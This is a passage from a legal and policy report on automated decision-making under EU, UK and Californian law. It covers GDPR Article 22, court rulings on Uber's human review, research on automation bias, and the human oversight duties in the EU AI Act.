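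Supporters of the clarification reasonably argue that the exception would be empty if "necessary" required proof that a person *could not* decide. People made credit decisions long before computers did, so a controller could almost never prove this, and legislators do not normally write empty exceptions. But the Working Party asked only whether human involvement was practical, and its example of the employer with tens of thousands of applicants shows that a controller can pass that test.

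Recital 38 can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the exception can apply even if a person could make the decision, but a court may still weigh that possibility along with the number of cases, the stakes and the cost. On the broader reading, that possibility is irrelevant, and any decision that a contract needs may be automated. The sentence about choosing between automated solutions favours the broader reading because it does not include human decision-making in the comparison. A recital cannot override an article, but the Court relied on Recital 71 to interpret Article 22 in SCHUFA and could use Recital 38 in the same way.

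If the stronger interpretation prevailed, the prohibition would still apply to controllers that have no contract with the person, such as a public authority with no statute authorising the decision. Lenders, insurers and employers would rarely need consent, and their customers and applicants would depend almost entirely on the safeguards that apply after the decision.

The June text did not go to a vote. AAVIT, a trade association, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states' ambassadors examined an Irish compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a revised text on 21 October. The late changes he lists concern trade secrets and a Commission report on the burden on small companies.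 Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and mentions German complaints about the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Recital 38 may have changed in the negotiations between June and October, so anyone relying on it should check its wording in the agreed mandate, document 14756/26.

Parliament has not yet settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex reports in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) that the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier version. The draft may still change considerably, because members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the privacy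 organisation noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies, and courts and regulators can still adopt the stricter reading of "necessary".

### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom has already made the change that critics feared the Commission would make. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A British lender no longer has to rely on contract, statute or explicit consent to use solely automated decisions. It needs only a legal ground for using the data, which can be its own legitimate interests.

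In return, Article 22C obliges the controller to tell people about significant solely automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties go further than the text of the EU rule in also covering decisions that a statute authorises. Article 22B still restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. The controller needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority for the decision.

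Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which is how European regulators had read the older text. But Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. A government could therefore remove a whole class of decisions from the rules without changing the safeguards.

A loan applicant would get much the same result under the British rule as under the EU rule on the stronger interpretation of Recital 38. In both places, software could refuse her first and a person would look at the case if she asked. The difference would matter more to someone a company scores without a contract with her. In Britain the company could rely on its legitimate interests, while in the EU it would have to fall under an exception.

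California's privacy regulator finalised rules in July 2025 that generally let people opt out of "automated decisionmaking technology" in advance. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, and must notify people before using such technology on them.

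Unlike Article 22, the Californian rule lets a business automate decisions without first finding an exception. Someone who ignores the notice gets an automated decision. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. This is close to the position under Article 22(3), since software decides first and a person is available on request. There are further exceptions to the opt-out for some uses in hiring and allocating work. The California Consumer Privacy Act, on which the rules rest, also exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many bank loans may fall outside the rules.

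The Californian statute expressly voids any contract term that waives or limits a consumer's rights under the act, so a landlord cannot hold tenants to a promise never to opt out. Consumers may still choose not to use some of these rights. Not using a right is legally different from waiving it, but people who overlook an opt-out may be no better protected than if they had signed it away.

### Platform workers

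The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, takes the opposite approach for people who work through digital platforms. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract, or any other equally detrimental decision. If fraud software flags a driver, the platform may use the alert, but a person must decide whether to block him. The rule protects self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

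On a strict reading, even a fraudulent account stays open until a member of staff acts, so platforms need people on duty at night. The legislators evidently accepted this because a suspended driver loses his income at once, and a review two weeks later comes too late to cover that week's rent.

A driver cannot waive this protection in the way Article 22 of the GDPR allows, because Article 10(5) has no exception for contract or consent. The directive's preamble explains that people who work through platforms often have no genuinely free choice, given the imbalance of power, so platforms should not rely on their consent to process their data. Once national law imposes the duty, a clause in the terms of service by which a driver accepted automatic suspension would not release the platform from it. National laws and collective agreements may give workers more protection than the directive does.

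The driver can still choose not to challenge a suspension, or settle a dispute about it afterwards, but he cannot release the platform in advance from having a person decide. Article 11 also entitles him to written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. If he requests a review, the platform must respond within two weeks.

All of this depends on national law, because a directive binds member states and does not by itself place duties on private companies. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver cannot enforce Article 10 directly against a private platform and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, where the platform may argue that his contract made the automated decision necessary. Even where Article 10 applies, a platform might satisfy its wording by having an employee approve two hundred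 suspensions an hour.

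## Judging whether the human review is real

An employee who approves two hundred driver suspensions an hour has eighteen seconds for each one. If that counts as meaningful human involvement, the drivers lose the protection of Article 22, so courts and regulators need a way to tell a token reviewer from one who actually considers each case.

### What regulators look for

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party called for a reviewer with authority and competence who considers all the relevant data. Regulators have since explained what this means in practice. The most detailed text is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). It uses "intervention" mainly for what this report calls involvement. The AP published the final version in July 2025. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) revised its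 draft guidance in March 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) covers the EU's own institutions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

None of these texts binds a court. The British one may gain more weight, because the ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the finished code into account.

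The reviewer needs *authority* to change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper. The AP gives the example of a manager who sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee but has not been taught how to correct the system. It also cites a study of Polish employment offices, where software sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The EDPS wants the job description to mention the power to override, and operators to be able to halt the whole system without reprisal. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, adds independence to these requirements.

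*Competence* means that the reviewer should be able to make the decision unaided, and should know which factors the software uses and how often it is wrong. The AP concedes that judging an algorithm can be harder than making the decision, and suggests using a team, such as a doctor working with someone who understands the model.

The reviewer needs more information than the score. A loan officer who sees only "0.5" can only agree or guess. The AP gives examples of facts that a person would notice and software might not: a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary sum into a suspicious one, an address field left blank because the person's address is protected, a warehouse worker who clocked in late after a dental appointment. A reviewer who reads "potential fraudster" first will interpret everything else in that light, so the AP suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the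 software's answer.

The Dutch authority sets no minimum review time, because a parking permit needs less than a child protection case. The EDPS recommends capping reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other duties during review. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person has to review every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody checks remain solely automated.

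Finally, the ICO expects the controller to record how a person was involved in each decision. The Dutch and EU regulators also want to know how often reviewers override the software's answer. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the metrics in the final Dutch text.

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers change one decision in a thousand, the software may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading. Both regulators therefore recommend that the controller plant misleading data or false outputs in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, a practice the AP calls mystery shopping. Recording overrides can also do harm, as the Polish case shows, because people who know their overrides are counted may make fewer of them. Asking reviewers to justify agreement as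 well as disagreement would remove some of that pressure.

A missing record of human review can itself be a problem. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined how the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, selects people for checks. According to the Belastingdienst's summary, the AP was concerned that meaningful human involvement did not always follow the automated selection, or that the administration could not yet prove that it did. The AP asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test the selection tools against the law.

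In Britain, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its findings on recruitment, reports that most employers regarded their tools as decision support because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read the answers of low scorers. It describes a manager who studies the candidates marked green, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates' rejections are solely automated because the manager only rubber-stamps them, even though the green candidates had a real review.

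A controller's answer can thus differ between applicants in the same process. An average of four minutes per application would hide this, since reviewers might spend twenty minutes on each green candidate and a few seconds on each red one. Anyone checking such a process should look at how long reviewers spend on cases where the software recommends the harmful outcome.

### What Uber's reviewers did

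Amsterdam courts have twice considered Uber's claim of human review. Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only raised a signal, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. The district court accepted this explanation in 2021, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

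On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim of human review for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, by a Serbian law firm, Uber had internal protocols that required employees to look beyond the software's information, but it did not explain how they had influenced these decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary on a labour-law site, adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on that conversation. Uber had not shown that its manual investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

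The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Uber gave both courts much the same account. The district court accepted a description of the procedure as sufficient, but the appeal court wanted to know what had happened in each driver's case and held the lack of an answer against Uber. Uber's rule that two employees must agree did not help it, because both could approve a recommendation mechanically.

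An employee who spends an hour comparing trip records with the fraud alert has reviewed the case, even if he has spoken to no one, so the ruling should not be read as requiring an interview. An interview is still useful evidence of review because it leaves a record and can bring in facts that the software lacks. But an employee can listen politely and then do what the software recommended, so evidence that interviews sometimes reverse the outcome would be stronger.

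The court decided a parallel case against Ola, a competing ride-hailing company, on the same day. Drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys. WageIndicator reports that the court held Ola was wrong to refuse this information, which must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. An earlier judgment against Ola, in March 2021, was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to know the logic behind an automated decision, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

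These rulings also make the right to an explanation depend on whether the human review was real. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) points out that the appeal court limited this right under Article 15 of the GDPR to solely automated decisions. He finds the court's reading of the text unconvincing and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though a person had been involved. Under the Dutch reading, a driver whose case an employee did consider has no right under Article 15 to know how the fraud score was built, even if the score made the employee suspicious. The AI Act fills part of that gap for high-risk systems.

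The drivers did not immediately get their information after winning on appeal. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the case of two drivers. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports accumulated penalties of €584,000, at €4,000 a day.

### What happens when people check software

The legal test is whether a person weighed the case. Experimenters have studied whether that makes any difference, and their older results are discouraging. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a computerised aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it even though the other instruments contradicted it.

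Studies of government decisions give a more mixed picture. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, which the researchers attribute to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used an algorithm with discriminatory results to help pursue families for fraud. The study does not rule out excessive deference to algorithms, since participants may have deferred too much to both the algorithm and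 the expert.

Advice can also change how officials weigh competing aims. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, gave 2,140 members of the public simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions but also made them give risk more weight relative to other aims. As a result, they lent 8.3% less in the loan task, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9% in the bail task. A reviewer can therefore consider every file and give reasons for each decision while applying a standard that the software has shifted.

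Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

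The study closest to the woman's loan application is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Researchers gave 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy recommendations about whom to lend to or hire. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice equally often, so human involvement did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender but were still affected by the participants' own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

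These professionals met several of the regulators' criteria, because they knew their field and could reject the advice. But they had no way to see the fault, because discrimination shows up as a pattern across hundreds of decisions and a reviewer sees one file at a time. Spending more time on each file would not help much.

The same thing happened in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), which used recommendations that simulated biased language models. In the study, 528 people screened CVs for sixteen occupations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

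Regulators mention training more often than any other remedy, but a trial among doctors in Pakistan suggests its limits. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed twenty hours of training in using AI. Half saw correct advice on six cases from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group averaged 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. The trial is small, and current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did.

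Reviewers may become less alert when the software makes fewer mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters software of differing quality. Those with the better software put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse software.

Some studies have also found reviewers doing well. Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the score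 alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, compared with 9% when staff made the decisions.

Unlike most experimental subjects, the hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the score. Their example supports the regulators' emphasis on information, and suggests that a reviewer who sees only what the software saw will add little. An analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is consistent with this. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone outperformed people.

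### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, bases a wider objection on the poor record of reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to supervise public-sector algorithms. He argues that the policies assume an ability people do not have, and that they also do harm, because giving a person the last word lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When asked about errors or bias, the agency points to the reviewer, the vendor points to the agency's duty to supervise, and nobody has to show that the tool works. If something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame for a choice made by senior officials.

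Green would shift the burden to the institution by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

Regulators have accepted part of this. The AP cites his warning about blaming reviewers, and cautions that attention to the review process can distract from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical. The EDPS denies that oversight is a "silver bullet", and says that a system needing frequent human correction should not be deployed until its owner has fixed it. The checklist, which builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), also asks institutions to measure how many errors their reviewers detect. But it is a voluntary self-assessment, so an institution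 can skip the measurement and still tell the public that a person checks every case. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the law, arguing that without continuous testing, human control may even worsen the effect on the people concerned.

Two replies to Green stand out to me. The first, which the Allegheny findings support, is that people can supervise an algorithm usefully if they have information of their own. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency with evidence of useful supervision could present it. The disagreement is then about who has to prove what, and his answer looks right for a benefits agency that chooses its software freely and whose claimants cannot go elsewhere. The second reply is practical, because abolishing the duty to involve a person would not by itself create the public review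 he wants, and in the meantime Article 22 at least forces a controller to find an exception or put someone in charge. Democratic approval of each model is also hardly conceivable for private lenders, so regulators would have to stand in for the public.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether there should be a right to a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four justifications for such a right against the state: that people decide more accurately, that the individual needs to take part and receive reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individualized enough, and that they harm third parties. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. People are often inaccurate and inconsistent, and they give poor reasons or none. He would restrict machine decisions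 where the technology cannot do the job, and elsewhere give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Among people whom the software gives a 20% chance of defaulting, about 20 in 100 should default. Calibration can be tested in a way that a loan officer's hunch cannot, and a court could order a lender to fix a model that fails the test.

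However, calibration alone is a weaker requirement than it may seem. If 10% of borrowers default and the software gives every applicant a score of 10%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but give the lender no information about any particular applicant. A useful right would also have to require that the software distinguish between applicants, and that its scores be calibrated within relevant groups as well as on average. Someone would need access to thousands of results to check calibration, because an applicant cannot judge it from her own refusal.

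A calibrated score also doesn't account for unusual cases. It can be accurate that 20 in 100 people with a certain history default, even if one applicant has that history only because the bank made an error. She needs a person who can consider a fact that was never in the data. Huq might reply that well-designed software would let her file a correction, but this works only for the errors its designers foresaw. A person can easily deal with the dentist's appointment and the protected address even if nobody foresaw them.

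Huq's argument is strongest on accuracy across a whole population, where the dispute depends on data that an organisation can collect. Anyone who supports human review because it prevents mistakes has to show that it does.

### When review is worth having

In a hypothetical benefits office, software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers read every case before the decision takes effect. They correct 150 of the errors (30%), but they also wrongly overturn 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions (2%). That leaves 350 missed errors and 190 new ones, a total of 540, which is 40 more than the software would have made without review.

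Reviewers who leave 98% of the correct decisions alone can still add more errors than they remove, because there are nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one. In 10,000 decisions, each percentage point of correct decisions overturned adds 95 errors, while each percentage point of errors caught removes five. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions would have to catch more than 38% of the errors to improve accuracy. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions.

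| Change to the example | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Reviewers catch 38% of errors | 190 | 190 | 500 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Software starts with 1,000 errors | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| Software starts with 100 errors | 30 | 198 | 268 |

In the last two rows, the same reviewers reduce mistakes when the system is wrong in one case out of ten, but nearly triple them when it is wrong in one case out of a hundred. They reduce mistakes only when the system's error rate is above 6.25%.

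An office can test whether review helps without knowing in advance which of its decisions are wrong. Review reduces mistakes if more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. In the example, 150 of the 340 changes were right, or 44%. To estimate that share, a senior official could decide 100 of the changed files again without knowing what the software or the reviewer had concluded. The office could also plant errors to see how many the reviewers miss. Reviewers probably miss a larger share of real errors, because planted ones tend to be cruder.

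Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that the 500 original errors were all refusals of people entitled to benefits, and the 190 new ones were all payments to people who were not. Review then gets 150 households the money they are owed but causes 190 undue payments. It is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an undue payment, and most people would probably set the ratio higher, since a family can lose its home over a refusal. Review would not be worthwhile if reviewers were mainly overturning correct approvals.

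The office could also send its reviewers only the 1,000 cases about which the software is least certain. If those contain 300 of the 500 errors, reviewers who perform as before would correct 90 and create 14 new ones, leaving 424 wrong decisions. They would also have ten times as long for each case. If that raised the share of errors they catch to 60%, the number of wrong decisions would fall to 334.

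This better arrangement is legally riskier. Nobody considers the other 9,000 cases, so those decisions are solely automated, and because the ICO rejects spot checks, reviewing the remaining cases doesn't change that. A British office could generally go ahead if it offered the safeguards afterwards, but an EU office would need a statute authorising the decisions. Without one, the EU office must have a person weigh all 10,000 cases. Conscientious review satisfies Article 22 even if it leaves 540 people with the wrong answer.

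## Applying the human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 22 concerns whether a person weighed each case, while the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates the system itself. The Act treats high-risk AI much like a lift or a toy. A company must build the system to set requirements before selling it, whoever uses it must use it properly, and public authorities supervise both. One requirement is that people can oversee the system while it runs.

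### Whether the system is high-risk

The AI Act covers only AI systems, meaning software that infers outputs such as predictions or decisions from its input. Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. If a council's program refuses a grant to everyone with savings above €16,000, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply, but the AI Act does not. A model trained on past loan files to predict which borrowers will default is an AI system.

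An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do, or because it is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because of its use. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists uses that include judging creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding on school admissions, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming essential public benefits.

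Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has not necessarily sold a recruitment tool. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A personnel department that sets up such a chatbot to rank applicants may therefore have to meet the design requirements as well as the rules for users.

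Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already done, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Recital 53 gives examples, such as software that sorts incoming documents, improves the wording of a draft, checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading, or translates papers for a file.

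The provider judges for itself whether its system meets a condition. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider relies on, but they have to persuade an authority to ask for its reasons.

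The exemption from high-risk classification is not available for any system that profiles people. Otherwise, a provider could claim it by describing scoring as preparatory work. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument by treating a score as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Under the AI Act, the classification does not depend on how the lender uses the score. If a lender talks to low scorers and refuses only 55 in 100, the agency that supplied the scores has probably made no decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but its model is still high-risk.

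### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The provider can build the means for this into the software or leave the deployer to put them in place. The provider of a credit model, for example, might add an override button and a chart of refusal rates, and warn in the instructions that scores are unreliable for people who have been self-employed for less than two years.

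These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers considerable discretion. The provision on automation bias is especially modest because overseers must be able to remain aware of the bias, but providers do not have to show that overseers resist it. Experiments with trained doctors suggest that awareness is not enough.

Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to reverse a refusal, but not that she review each application. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applications a year, and one qualified employee watches the refusal rates, reads twenty files a month and can switch the software off. This arrangement may well satisfy the AI Act, yet nearly all the refusals are solely automated decisions. At another bank, an officer considers every application carefully but has no way to halt a faulty model. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to that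 bank's decisions, but the model's provider may have breached Article 14 of the AI Act.

An overseer who monitors the whole system with good statistics can spot discrimination that can't be seen in any single file. Sending reviewers only the cases about which the software is least certain would also fit easily with the AI Act, but it is legally risky under Article 22 of the GDPR.

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system. No outside body has to confirm that an overseer could do what Article 14 describes in practice.

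### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies a person at a distance by comparing her face or another physical feature with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If cameras at a stadium match a spectator to a list of banned fans, two members of staff must each confirm the match before anyone removes him. The rule does not cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner, because that only confirms a claimed identity.

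Recital 73 makes the two-person check fairly light. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the operator, and the system's logs may record their confirmations automatically. As the Uber cases suggest, two employees can both click "confirm" without looking closely, although requiring them to verify *separately* at least stops one from adopting the other's answer.

The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most damage in those areas, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) still bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Article 5 contains the same restriction for live identification.

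These rules come closer than anything else in the act to requiring a human decision. But they limit the deployer, and Article 14(5) gives the man at the stadium no right to request the second checker himself.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could cite the word "support" against an employer who appoints a qualified overseer but overloads her with other work. Deployers may otherwise organise their staff as they like, provided they carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions.

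The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a related duty in Article 4, which had required every provider and deployer to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The regulation did not change Article 26(2), so a bank can still be in breach if the person overseeing its credit model does not understand it, even if the bank has offered her every available course.

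The deployer must also monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone when someone learns about a mistake a year later. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using high-risk AI at work. For Annex III uses, the deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This applies even when a person decides, so a claimant can learn about a score that she would not have learned about through Article 22.

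Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most systems in Annex III. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight and send the results to the authority. A public body may not use a system that it finds is not registered in the EU database.

### The right to an explanation

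Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, covering the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

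The right to an explanation in Article 86 is most useful where a person took part in the decision, because it applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right, and the GDPR already covers solely automated decisions. On the Dutch reading of the GDPR, a driver cannot find out how his fraud score was built if an employee really considered his case. Article 86 would entitle him to know what part the score played in the decision, though probably not to see the formula. He is covered because Annex III includes systems that evaluate people at work, and Recital 57 extends this to people who work through platforms.

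The phrase "on the basis of" will cause disputes. If a loan officer sees a low score, asks for payslips and refuses the loan because of them, the bank can argue that it did not decide "on the basis of" the score. The applicant can reply that the officer would not have asked for her payslips without the low score.

Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation, but neither it nor any other article of the AI Act requires the bank to reconsider, listen to her or put a person in charge of her case. She can use the explanation to challenge the decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR if it was solely automated, or under consumer, equality or administrative law if it was not.

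### Courts and elections

Annex III lists AI as high-risk when it helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The same applies to AI used this way in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects. Software that anonymises judgments or handles messages between staff is not high-risk, because it does not affect the outcome of a case.

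Recital 61 allows AI to support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article of the Act repeats this. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty on its own, so a ministry that let software decide small claims would not breach the AI Act merely by ignoring Recital 61. The ministry would still have to meet the high-risk requirements, and it would face separate objections under Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to a fair trial. The recital also gives no test for whether a decision is human-driven when a judge reads a model's draft judgment for two minutes and signs it.

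The other entry under the same heading covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans a campaign's canvassing routes. The deployer of a persuasive chatbot will probably be the campaign, so the people responsible for overseeing the chatbot and able to stop it would want it to succeed. A voter who talks to the chatbot also has no right to an explanation, because nobody has made a decision about her.

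The entry concerns votes, so it does not cover AI that governments use once elected. A model used to draft a housing bill or advise a minister on the budget is not high-risk under this entry, however much it influences the final bill or budget.

### Why consent makes no difference

Article 22 of the GDPR gives the data subject a right, and she can agree to a solely automated decision in advance. Under the AI Act, the provider and deployer owe their oversight duties to the public, and Articles 14 and 26 have no exception for consent or contract.

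A bank might offer a slightly lower interest rate to customers who accept that nobody will oversee its credit model. Part of this agreement might be valid under Article 22 of the GDPR if the customer had a real choice, but it would have no effect under the AI Act, and the bank would still need a competent overseer. This also makes practical sense. If one person oversees the model for all 10,000 applicants, one applicant cannot waive her share of that oversight without affecting everyone else's.

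The legislators wrote consent into the Act where they wanted it to matter. People must consent before taking part in most real-world tests of unfinished high-risk systems, and the new ban on sexual images of identifiable people does not apply if the person depicted has explicitly consented. By contrast, Recital 15 defines biometric identification "irrespective of whether the individual has given its consent or not".

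A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, but the two companies may agree to divide the duties differently. The agreement only settles which company carries out each duty, and the affected person cannot join it to release either company from those duties.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 belongs to the affected person, who can choose not to ask for one. A clause in her loan agreement waiving the right in advance should be unenforceable, because the article allows exceptions only where EU or national law provides them. Unlike California's statute, however, its text does not expressly prohibit such clauses.

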